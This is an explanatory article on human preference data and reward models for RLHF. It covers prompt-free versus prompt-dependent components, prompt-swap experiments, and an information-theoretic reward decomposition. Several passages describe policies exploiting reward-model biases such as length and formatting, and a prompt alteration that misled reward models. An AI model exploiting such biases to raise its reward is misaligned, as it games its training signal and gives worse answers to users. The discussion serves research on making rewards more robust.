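# Separating universal from task-specific components of human preference data

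## What are preference data, and what would make part of them universal?

Preference data are records of choices between texts. A person reads a request and two responses to it, then marks the better response. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these records and use them to train their models to give responses that people like. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers adopted it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

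Some of what a model learns from these choices may apply to any request, such as a preference for longer answers, bullet points or a confident tone. The rest depends on what the user asked.

### From a choice to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt (the user's request), two responses to it, and a label showing which response the judge preferred. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), paid annotators commonly rate pairs on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers often reduce to a plain win for one side. A six-week contract worth about half a million dollars is considered small. Another source is Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous responses from two randomly assigned models and learn the models' names only after voting. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language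 Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 Arena votes. In about a third of them, the visitor declared a tie or rejected both responses.

Some preference pairs can be labeled without a judge. For example, a developer can ask a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, ask again without that rule, and label the poem that obeys the rule as preferred. In many public datasets, a strong language model judges the pairs. How much the leading companies rely on such labels is unknown, though according to Lambert they still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

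A label only compares responses, so the preferred one may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other. Labels are also noisy. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement between annotators at about 65%, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, but people are also inconsistent in their own judgments. In an experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and covers only how chatbots use memory, but the result is a reason not to read every disagreement as a difference in values.

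From many pairs, developers fit a reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt *x* and a response *y* into a single number, the reward *r(x, y)*. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a judge prefers the first response is a logistic function, σ, of the reward gap, which is the first response's score minus the second's. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to score the preferred response in each pair above the rejected one. It does this by minimising the average of −log σ(gap) over all pairs, where the gap is now the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Adding the same constant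 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, because both depend only on the gaps.

The reward then serves as a target. In reinforcement learning, the language model in training (the policy) writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

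The second term penalizes drift from the model at the start of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N, in which a developer draws N responses to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This works without any further training, but the result still depends on which answers the reward model scores highly.

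Either procedure searches for high scores, so it also finds scores that are high by mistake. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. The same search can also magnify small biases in the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF "dramatically amplifies" a slight bias towards longer responses in the preference data.

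### One pair, two prompts

Two invented texts explain how to boil eggs. The short one reads "Six minutes, then straight into cold water." The long one has a heading, a table of times for soft, medium and hard yolks, numbered steps and a note on altitude. If a cook with eggs already in the pan asks when to take them out for a soft yolk, the short text is plainly better. The long text is better if a hostel manager asks for a sheet to pin up above the kitchen stove, and the short one is then almost useless.

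A reward model that takes the prompt into account can represent this. It might put the short text 2 points ahead for the cook and 2 points behind for the manager, which gives the short text an 88% chance of winning for the cook and 12% for the manager. A reward model that scores the texts alone must use the same gap for both requests. Suppose three quarters of the training prompts resemble the manager's. The short text then wins about 31% of all comparisons, and the best single gap is 0.8 in favour of the long one. That reward model would look as if it had learned a human taste for length and formatting, although nobody in the example likes length for its own sake. It would predict most of the training comparisons correctly, but it would wrongly favour the long text for every cook.

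Fitting a Bradley-Terry model does not prevent the reward model from ignoring prompts. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu et al., 2025) points out that a dataset seldom contains the same two responses under different prompts, so training can widen the reward gap in every pair without using the prompts at all.

Pairs of responses whose preference reverses with context are easy to construct. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the prompt and the two responses stay the same while an added context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better essay depends on whether the reader wants nutritional and historical facts or the economics of the food industry. Because the examples are synthetic, they show that reversals are possible but not how common they are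 in ordinary use.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Writers on the subject call a preference universal, general or shared in at least three senses, and much confusion comes from sliding between them. A formula from Fradkin and colleagues helps to keep them apart. They write the weight that user *i* gives to features of a response, such as its length or its use of tables, when the prompt is *p*, as a sum:

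$$\beta_{ip} = \beta_0 + B h_p + \nu_i$$

Here β₀ is the average weight, *h_p* describes the prompt, *B* gives the shift the prompt causes, and ν_i is the user's personal deviation. The paper's example is a user who usually likes detailed explanations but wants a short one today. ν_i represents the usual preference, and *B h_p* represents today's.

A preference can be universal in the sense that the prompt doesn't affect it, so *B* is zero for that feature. Mao and colleagues use this sense when they split a reward into a prompt-free part, which is the same for a given response under any prompt, and a part that varies with the prompt.

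A preference can also be universal in the sense that it is recurring, meaning that β₀ keeps its sign when the formula is fitted to datasets from other websites or other kinds of task. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for features that predict which response won. Two did so consistently: direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting in place of prose paragraphs. Most others were specific to particular datasets, and some changed sign between datasets. A flippant joke raises a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowers it in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

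Finally, a preference can be universal in the sense that all annotators share it, which means that ν_i in the formula is close to zero for everyone. Few style preferences are universal in this sense. Fradkin and colleagues found that Arena users differ in their tastes for length and tables, and differ widely even in how much they value accuracy. When they simulated choosing among the responses of ten models, choosing by the prompt alone beat the best single model 54% of the time, and choosing by both the prompt and the user's tastes beat it 65% of the time. Annotators can also disagree widely on questions with no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many judgments on each pair of responses to open-ended requests, and on some pairs the votes split almost evenly across all the options.

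A preference may pass one of these tests and fail another. Formatting recurs across datasets, yet Movva and colleagues found it the most divisive feature among the annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset built around differences in values. They estimate that 18% of those annotators lean towards paragraphs over lists. One person might dislike emoji whatever the prompt, while another doesn't mind them. If most requests in most datasets call for thorough answers, people will prefer longer answers on average in those datasets, but a cook in a hurry, as in the egg example, will still prefer a shorter one.

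Almost everyone presumably prefers on-topic answers, and this preference recurs in the data, but no one can tell whether an answer is on topic without knowing the question. The preference therefore belongs entirely to the prompt-dependent part of the reward, even though it is widely shared. So a finding that people everywhere want the same thing does not show that a reward model could learn it from the responses alone.

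Averaging can also make a preference look shared when it is not. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gives direct responses a reward about 0.4 higher. The gap would be the same if every annotator chose the direct answer six times out of ten. Pitis and colleagues, building on earlier work, describe this way of combining differing preferences as a Borda count, a voting method that ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat on each ballot. The winner gets a higher reward for everyone, and nothing in the reward shows that a minority disagreed.

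The strictest standard comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply "under all conceivable circumstances". Pitis and colleagues, who quote him, think many preference queries, perhaps most, ask for judgments that are not basic, because some further fact about the user could reverse them. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

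### Universal does not mean spurious

A spurious feature predicts preference in the data but does not make the response better. The prompt-free part of preference need not be spurious, though Mao and colleagues come near to equating the two. They read a large prompt-free gap as a sign of prejudice, since one response scores higher before the prompt is taken into account. That reading is plausible for length but much less so for clear grammar, which readers want in both a condolence letter and a bug report. A reward model that gives clear grammar a higher score everywhere is right nearly everywhere, although a request for dialogue in broken English would be an exception.

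The opposite combination also occurs, where a bias comes from one dataset and is still spurious. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability win 34 percentage points less often than others. Three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to sustainability is an unlikely explanation. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what those users had asked. The annotators were judging relevance, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise environmental advice even when users ask for it.

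A preference for longer answers can reflect both rater bias and a real difference in content. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists length, an assertive tone and agreement with the user among the qualities that raise ratings even though nobody asked the raters to judge them. But longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two methods for weakening the link between length and reward. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer response.

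Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore define length bias more narrowly. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they wrote a correct solution, a wordier version of it and an incorrect solution. The wordier solutions averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. They say a reward model has a length bias if wordiness alone changes how often it picks the correct solution over the incorrect one. A model without this bias may still be sensitive to length in general. The definition works because mathematics has a standard of quality that does not come from the preference labels. A condolence letter has no such standard, so people can dispute whether a feature of it is spurious or a real merit.

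Spurious features are dangerous because a policy can use them to raise its reward without giving better answers. The reward's response to such a feature is called an exploitable bias. One reason to look for these biases in the part of the reward common to all prompts is that a policy can add headings to an answer on any subject, so an error about headings can be exploited everywhere, while an error about sustainability can be exploited only where the subject can come up. However, errors confined to single tasks may be numerous, and harder to notice. It is therefore an open question whether preference data contain a shared part at all, in any of the three senses, and whether that part carries most of the exploitable bias.

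## How well can preferences be predicted without reading the prompt?

One way to look for a universal component of preferences is to remove or replace the prompt. If preferences depend mostly on the responses themselves, a reward model should produce similar reward gaps under the wrong prompt, and a program that sees only the two responses should predict the human label well. Researchers have tried both tests, but the results can differ because the first examines a trained model, which may neglect patterns in the human choices that the second examines directly.

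### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on preference pairs from two of the datasets used to train it. They computed the reward gap between the two responses in each pair with the original prompt, then again with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, so on average the model scored one response above the other by about the same margin even when the prompt didn't match.

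Ordinary training can leave a model making little use of the prompt, because a pair has little effect on training once the preferred response scores well above the other, whatever produced the gap. For the loss −log σ(gap), the gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the gap is 0. If the model has already learned from length and tone to score the preferred response 4 points higher, the magnitude is 0.018, about one twenty-eighth as large, so the pair does little to teach the model what the prompt would add. Pairs that length and tone get wrong still produce large gradients, but a large model can sometimes fit those by memorising the responses.

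Showing the model the same pair under two prompts may not solve the problem. Mao and colleagues took pairs from SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments, and added copies with the labels reversed. Each copy's prompt ended with a request for the longest or the shortest possible response, whichever justified the reversal. A model that ignores the prompt cannot fit both versions of a pair. Yet a small reward model trained in the usual way on the mixture developed a strong prompt-free preference for the comments that Reddit users had rejected. It averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, compared with 52.0% for a model trained on the unaltered pairs. Mao and colleagues think the model came to rely on length because length was the easiest thing to learn. The model had only a billion parameters, and a larger one might have done better.

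The swap test is weaker evidence against the reward model than it appears. A random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant. Someone shown two recipes as answers to a question about mortgage law might still judge the clearer recipe better, and a reward model that scored it higher would not be obviously wrong. The test pairs also came from the model's training data, so it may have memorised them. A harder test would use prompts that both responses could sensibly answer, like the cook's and the hostel manager's requests in the egg example.

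Since training depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, a reward model could score both recipes much lower under the mortgage question and still leave the gap unchanged. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures the fall in score under a wrong prompt separately. A large fall shows that the model's scores reflect whether an answer is on topic, but the model may still rank two answers by features unrelated to the request.

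### Predicting human choices from the responses alone

Movva and colleagues tested how well annotators' choices can be predicted from the responses alone. They used a general-purpose OpenAI model to convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtracted one response's embedding from the other's and fitted a logistic regression to predict which response the annotator had chosen. In a second version, they embedded the prompt and response together. For a rough upper bound on performance, they also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset.

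The table gives their results as AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PRISM is a dataset whose annotators were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion.

| Dataset | Responses only | Prompt and responses | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
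| Arena | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.833 |

Adding the prompt helped slightly on three datasets and hurt slightly on two, raising the average from 0.703 to 0.704. Responses alone gave about three quarters of the reward model's improvement over chance, and nearly all of it on Arena.

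This is good evidence that much of what is predictable about these choices can be predicted from the responses, but weaker evidence that the prompt adds nothing, because the method had little chance of detecting what the prompt adds. Subtracting one embedding from the other removes whatever the prompt contributes equally to both. A linear rule also gives each feature one fixed weight, so it can't reward brevity for one request and detail for another unless the embedding already expresses how well the response fits the request. Appending a separate embedding of the prompt would do even less, because that embedding is the same whichever response comes first, and Movva and colleagues had randomised the order.

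The fine-tuned reward model can combine the prompt and response in more complicated ways, and it did much better on HH-RLHF. Some of that advantage may come from using the prompt, but it may equally come from capturing more detail in the responses than an embedding does. Fine-tuning the same model without the prompts would help to separate these explanations, but Movva and colleagues report no such comparison. They also filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the figures apply to more open-ended requests.

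### Deleting the problem

Predicting preferences without the question seems least promising in mathematics, where whether a solution is correct depends on the problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for reasoning without the question in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Developers train these models on solutions marked correct or incorrect to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The test therefore concerns how models judge solutions and provides little direct evidence about human preferences.

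Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem and measured how much the reward changed when they altered the input. Deleting the problem statement generally changed it least. Pairing solutions with the wrong problems changed it more, and replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones changed it most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Reducing each solution to its final answer also caused large changes.

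They then used the altered rewards for best-of-N selection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork model chose among 16 solutions from a strong seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. The two Llama models, one of which scores whole solutions and the other each step, chose among eight solutions from a much weaker one-billion-parameter model.

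| Reward model | No selection | Problem shown | Problem deleted | Wrong problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama, whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, step by step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues call the loss from deleting the problem minor and conclude that reward models respond more to whether a solution is internally consistent than to whether it solves the problem. The Skywork row is weak evidence because selection gained only about two points there. In the second row, deleting the problem removed 3 of the 10.4 points that selection had gained. That is nearly a third of the benefit, though it is still striking that the rest remained.

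The last column indicates that these models use the problem statement when they have one. Showing the wrong problem eliminated the whole gain for both Llama models, but it would do no more harm than showing none if the models ignored the problem. When the problem is missing, the solution itself usually supplies enough of it, since worked solutions tend to repeat the given quantities and name what they are solving for.

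This also differs from Mao and colleagues' finding that a wrong prompt barely changed the gaps. The tasks may explain the difference. Two chat responses in a training pair often differ in length and polish, which a model can judge under any prompt. Eight attempts at one problem by the same model probably look very similar, so the reward model has to rely more on whether the working is right.

### Rewording the prompt

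A reward model that reads the prompt may still not use it well. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench inputs altered in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy by 8 to 16 percentage points. The paraphrases reworded the responses as well as the prompt, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

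Wu and colleagues also tested changes to only the prompt. In one, they encoded it in Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and added a note explaining the cipher. This nearly hides the prompt from a model that can't decode it. Of the seven models that output a score directly, six picked the better response 60% to 68% of the time, down from between 71% and 92%. Most of these six lost more than half of their advantage over chance. The seventh fell from 92% to 28%. Losing the prompt alone shouldn't push a model that far below chance, so the encoded text itself must have lowered its accuracy further, and it may have distorted the other results too.

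One of the seven, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, is a sibling of the model that Mao and colleagues tested. It fell only from 71% to 66%, which fits their finding that the model they tested relied heavily on the responses. But their result may not carry over to other reward models, since Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size, fell from 91% to 66%.

In another alteration, Wu and colleagues pasted the better response into the prompt and told the model to ignore it. One model's accuracy dropped from 87% to 44%. The request had not changed, so a shift in the reward gap here reflects the prompt's wording rather than what the user wants. They reduced this brittleness by training a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, which cut the average accuracy loss on RewardBench's harder chat questions from 16.6 points to 8.7. Paraphrasing the prompts instead worked less well in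 early trials.

These results complicate the division of a reward into prompt-independent and prompt-dependent parts, because the prompt-dependent part includes any reaction to the prompt, sensible or not. A large prompt-dependent part therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward model has learned task-specific judgment.

### Responses give away their prompts

Movva and colleagues suggest that the prompt added so little to their predictions because responses often imply it. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" reveals the destination and the budget.

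A program can predict preferences without seeing the prompt even when those preferences are not universal, because the responses can reveal the task. Imagine a dataset of children's stories and contracts in which people always prefer playful wording in the stories and dry wording in the contracts. The preference depends entirely on the request, yet a program that never sees the request can tell a story from a contract, apply the right rule to each and predict every choice.

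Information theory puts a limit on what such comparisons can show. Write *L* for the label, *X* for the prompt and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ for the responses. Then

$$I(L; X \mid Y_1, Y_2) \;\le\; H(X \mid Y_1, Y_2)$$

The left side is the information the prompt adds about the label once the responses are known. The right side is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains after reading the responses. If the responses reveal the prompt completely, the right side is zero, so the prompt can't improve the prediction, however strongly people's preferences depend on the prompt.

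In practice, responses reveal only part of the prompt. A reader can tell from the two texts about eggs that somebody asked about boiling eggs, but not whether it was a cook at the stove or a manager who wanted instructions to post on the wall. Responses probably reveal the subject of a request better than who asked or why. In a test like Movva and colleagues', preferences that depend on the subject would then seem predictable without the prompt, while those that depend on the user's purpose would mostly look like noise.

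The objection also applies to the swap test. When a researcher pairs a response with a different question, the response still implies its original one, and a reward model might be scoring it against that implied question. This would be a flaw in the model, but a different one from scoring long answers higher regardless of the question.

### Same responses, several prompts

To separate these explanations, researchers would need people to judge the same two responses under several prompts. Let ℓ_jk be the log-odds that people prefer the first response of pair *j* when they see prompt *k*:

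$$\ell_{jk} = a_j + b_{jk}$$

Here *a_j* is the pair's average over the prompts, and *b_jk* is the departure from that average under prompt *k*. An ordinary dataset shows each pair under only one prompt, so we can estimate only the sum of the two terms. More data of this kind can't separate them without further assumptions, which the methods in the next section supply. With several prompts per pair, we can separate the terms using the human choices themselves.

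Both responses would have to be plausible answers to each prompt, or the judges would face the recipe-and-mortgage problem. Each combination would also need many judges, because when opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the percentage is about 11 points with 20 judges and 5 points with 100.

Researchers could then run a reward model on the same combinations. If people's choices stay the same across prompts, the preference is independent of the prompt, at least for the prompts tried. If the choices shift and the model's score gaps shift with them, any success at predicting ordinary labels without the prompt must come partly from leakage. If the choices shift but the score gaps don't, the reward model misses something that people consider.

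No published study appears to have run this design in full with human judges. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) came closest in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*. They searched four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarising and paraphrasing, for pairs of instructions that look alike but need different responses. For example, one instruction asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other for those in additive models. The judge sees one instruction and both responses, and has to pick the response that belongs to that instruction. A judge who saw only the responses would average 50%.

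People chose the correct response 82.8% of the time, compared with 53.6% for reward models built on LLaMA-7B and fine-tuned on the same four datasets. The reward models failed to use information that people use. Leakage can't explain the human result, because both responses were shown whichever instruction applied. The human figure is an estimate based on majority votes by three of the study's own authors on 100 examples. The task also mostly involves matching an answer to its question, which is narrower than preferring one adequate answer to another.

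Reward models have improved since 2023. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote a separate prompt to suit each of four responses. A model without access to the prompt would get half of the pairwise comparisons right, and the best model they tested got 70%. However, the correct answers come from the way the test was built, and people inspected only a fifth of the examples. The synthetic reversals from Pitis and colleagues also have the right form, but they have the same limitation that their correct answers come from how they were built.

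*PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark of when a chatbot should act on a user's known preferences. It includes a human check on 200 pairs of situations, in which two annotators independently judged whether the preference applied in each situation and marked every acceptable reply. Both confirmed the benchmark's intended direction in 180 pairs, so people can agree closely on how context changes what a user wants. But two annotators are too few to measure how divided opinion is, and marking acceptable replies is a different task from choosing the better of two replies.

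All of these studies also chose or wrote their examples so that the context would matter. They can show that people's preferences depend on the prompt and how well reward models capture this. To learn how often a change of prompt would reverse an ordinary preference, researchers would have to draw pairs of responses at random from a dataset such as Arena and ask people to judge them again under other plausible requests.

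## How can a reward be split into a prompt-free and a prompt-dependent part?

Researchers have few human judgments of the same two responses under several prompts, but a reward model can score any response under any prompt. Mao and colleagues use these scores to split the reward gap between two responses into a part that stays the same under every prompt and a part that changes with the prompt. They then use the split to choose which preference pairs to train on.

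### The additive form and its two conditions

The method assumes that a reward is a sum of two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{free}}(y) + r_{\text{dep}}(x,y)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, preference probabilities depend only on the reward gap between two responses, so the method works with gaps. For a given pair of responses, let *g(x)* be the reward gap under prompt *x* and let *d* be the prompt-free gap. The prompt-dependent gap is then *g(x) − d*. This holds for any value of *d*, so the additive form alone does not determine the size of the prompt-free part.

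Mao and colleagues use information theory to choose *d*. They turn each gap into a probability with the logistic function σ, then consider a random choice in which the first response is selected with that probability. They compare four such choices.

| Choice | Probability of picking the first response |
|---|---|
| *L*_full, from the whole gap | σ(*g(x)*) |
| *L*_avg, from the model's average preference | average of σ(*g(x)*) over prompts |
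| *L*_free, from the prompt-free gap | σ(*d*) |
| *L*_dep, from the prompt-dependent gap | σ(*g(x) − d*) |

Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent. The method imposes two conditions:

$$I(L_{\text{dep}}; L_{\text{avg}}) = 0, \qquad I(L_{\text{free}}; L_{\text{avg}}) = I(L_{\text{free}}; L_{\text{full}})$$

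The left equation means that the prompt-dependent choice contains no information about which response the model prefers on average across prompts. The right equation means that the prompt-free choice is as informative about this average preference as about the model's preference under the actual prompt, so averaging over prompts loses none of the prompt-free information.

A useless split also satisfies both conditions. Suppose we add a very large number to the prompt-dependent gap of every pair and subtract the same number from the prompt-free gap. The sums are still correct, but *L*_dep now always picks the first response and *L*_free always picks the second. A choice that never varies carries no information, so every mutual information term above is zero and both equations hold.

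Mao and colleagues exclude this case by looking for the split that maximises the entropy of *L*_dep, subject to the two conditions. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a choice between two responses, it ranges from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when the odds are even.

### The rule for finding the prompt-free gap

They prove that the following rule solves the problem. For each pair of responses, choose *d* so that

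$$\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(g_k - d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where *g_k* is the gap under prompt *k* and the weights *w_k* add up to 1. After we subtract *d*, the model favours neither response on average over the prompts.

Because *d* is the same under every prompt, *L*_free contains no information about the prompt, so there is none for averaging over prompts to remove. That gives the equation on the right. The rule also makes the two values of *L*_dep equally likely for every pair of responses, so *L*_dep has an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible value. Since *L*_avg depends only on the pair, it is independent of *L*_dep, which gives the equation on the left.

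A solution always exists if the rewards are bounded. As *d* increases, every term in the sum falls, so the total drops steadily from near 1 to near 0 and equals 1/2 at exactly one value of *d*.

However, other splits can achieve the same entropy. For example, a dataset could contain two equally common pairs, with the model preferring the first response 70% of the time on average in each. A split could leave the prompt-dependent part favouring the first response 60% of the time in one pair and 40% in the other. This split would satisfy both conditions, and *L*_dep would still have an entropy of 1 bit across the dataset. Requiring even odds within every pair is therefore an additional choice, but a reasonable one, because a preference that comes from the prompt shouldn't favour either response before anyone has seen the prompt.

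### A worked example

Suppose a reward model puts the first response 3 points ahead under one prompt and 1 point behind under another, and the prompts have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. We need to solve

$$0.8\,\sigma(3-d) + 0.2\,\sigma(-1-d) = 0.5$$

Binary search finds *d* by repeatedly halving an interval that must contain it. If all rewards lie between −5 and 5, *d* must lie between −10 and 10. At the midpoint, 0, the left side is 0.82, which is too high, so *d* must be larger. At 5 it is 0.10, so *d* must be smaller. At 2.5 it is 0.504, still slightly too high. Eleven halvings narrow the interval to a width of less than 0.01, near *d* = 2.52.

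The prompt-dependent gaps are then 0.48 and −3.52. They correspond to probabilities of 62% and 3% that the first response is preferred, which average to 50% with the weights above. Under this split, the model has a strong prompt-free preference for the first response, but the prompt-dependent part more than cancels it for the less common prompt.

The rule produces a prompt-free gap for each pair of responses, but there may be no set of prompt-free scores that fits all the gaps. Suppose response A compares with B as in the example, and B compares with C in the same way. A is then 6 points ahead of C under the common prompt and 2 points behind under the other. The prompt-free gap is 2.52 between A and B and also between B and C, so scores that fit both gaps would put A 5.04 points ahead of C, but the rule gives 5.49.

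### Why not take the plain average?

A simpler definition of the prompt-free gap would be the weighted average of the gaps, which is 2.2 in the example. Another would be the single gap that reproduces the model's average preference, which is 1.49 here because the model picks the first response 82% of the time on average. The table compares the three definitions on this example and on the egg example from the first section, where the long text is 2 points ahead for three quarters of the prompts and 2 points behind for the rest.

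| Gaps and weights | *d* from the rule | Plain average | Gap matching the average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (0.8) and −1 (0.2) | 2.52 | 2.20 | 1.49 |
| 2 (0.75) and −2 (0.25) | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A poster by Mao and colleagues describes the prompt-free gap as showing which response the reward model prefers when the prompt is unknown. Their *d* always has the right sign, because it is positive exactly when the model picks the first response more than half the time on average, but its size is not always right. The last column shows the gap for a reward model that scores the texts alone and matches the average preference.

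Mao and colleagues reject the plain average over prompts because a few extreme rewards can dominate it. In their example, one response gets a million under 0.1% of prompts and 0 under the rest, while the other gets 0 under those prompts and 1 under the rest. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, so the response that loses under 99.9% of prompts looks far better. They add that rewards under different prompts can have different scales, since adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged.

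The argument about constants has two weaknesses. First, the constants cancel if we average reward gaps instead of rewards and use the same prompts for both responses. Second, the constants are not arbitrary in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. When they first subtracted the average score of reference responses to each prompt, the human helpfulness ratings of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The original scores therefore contained some useful information about quality across prompts.

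The argument about extreme values is stronger, and it doesn't require rewards of a million. With gaps of 1 and −6 and the same weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the plain average is −0.4, while *d* is 0.49. The average favours the second response, although the model prefers the first under the more common prompt. Whether that is a mistake depends on what reward gaps mean. If a gap of −6 means that the first response would do serious harm under the rarer prompt, the plain average should count it heavily. Pitis and colleagues average gaps this way when they combine a user's possible intentions. They argue that ideal judgments should follow expected utility, which weighs each outcome by both its value and its likelihood. The rule for *d* limits how much any one prompt can contribute, so it works more like a vote among prompts.

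### Which prompts, and with what weights?

The rule needs a set of prompts and a weight for each. In theory, the weight is the probability that a prompt was the source of the two responses. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x \mid y_1,y_2) \propto P(x)\,P(y_1,y_2 \mid x)$$

Mao and colleagues therefore draw prompts from the dataset and weight each by how likely it was to produce the two responses. If a language model wrote the responses and its parameters are available, they can calculate this likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words).

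For responses of ordinary length, this exact calculation would give nearly all the weight to the original prompt. Suppose each response has 200 tokens and a wrong prompt makes every token 5% less likely. The two responses together are about a billion times less likely under the wrong prompt. With all the weight on the original prompt, *d* equals the ordinary reward gap, and the method classifies the whole preference as prompt-free. Responses that reveal their prompts therefore cause the same problem here as in the previous section's tests.

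For other datasets, Mao and colleagues use a simpler approximation. They take *K* prompts, always including the original one, which gets a fixed weight *p*. The remaining *K* − 1 prompts share the rest equally. This avoids the problem of near-total weight on one prompt, but *p* is now an assumption instead of a measurement, and it can largely determine the result. If *p* is above one half and *g*₀ is the gap under the original prompt, the rule implies

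$$|g_0 - d| \le \ln\frac{1}{2p-1}$$

When *p* is 0.8, the prompt-dependent gap under the original prompt is at most 0.51 in either direction, whatever scores the model gives under the other prompts. The limit is 0.22 when *p* is 0.9 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.6. When *p* is 1, the entire gap counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate, since no test with another prompt has confirmed that the preference depends on the prompt. They do not report the values of *p* and *K* in their experiments.

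The method needs no second reward model, but it requires 2*K* scores per pair instead of two, and these scores go out of date as the reward model trains.

### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues want the reward model to learn large prompt-dependent gaps and small prompt-free ones. They use *d* only to decide when to train on each pair. They don't subtract it from the reward, because they consider the split too inexact for the remainder to serve as a score.

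Here, *d* is the prompt-free reward of the response the annotator preferred minus that of the other response. At each step, the program draws pairs from the dataset and computes *d* for each. Pairs below a threshold go into the next training batch, and the rest return to the dataset, where they can be drawn again a limited number of times. The program then splits the recent values of *d* into a low and a high group and gradually moves the threshold towards the boundary between them.

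Negative values of *d* count as small. They occur when the model's prompt-free preference contradicts the label. Training on such a pair either weakens that preference or teaches the model more about the prompt. When *d* is large and positive, the model already favours the preferred response for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and another update might increase its reliance on them.

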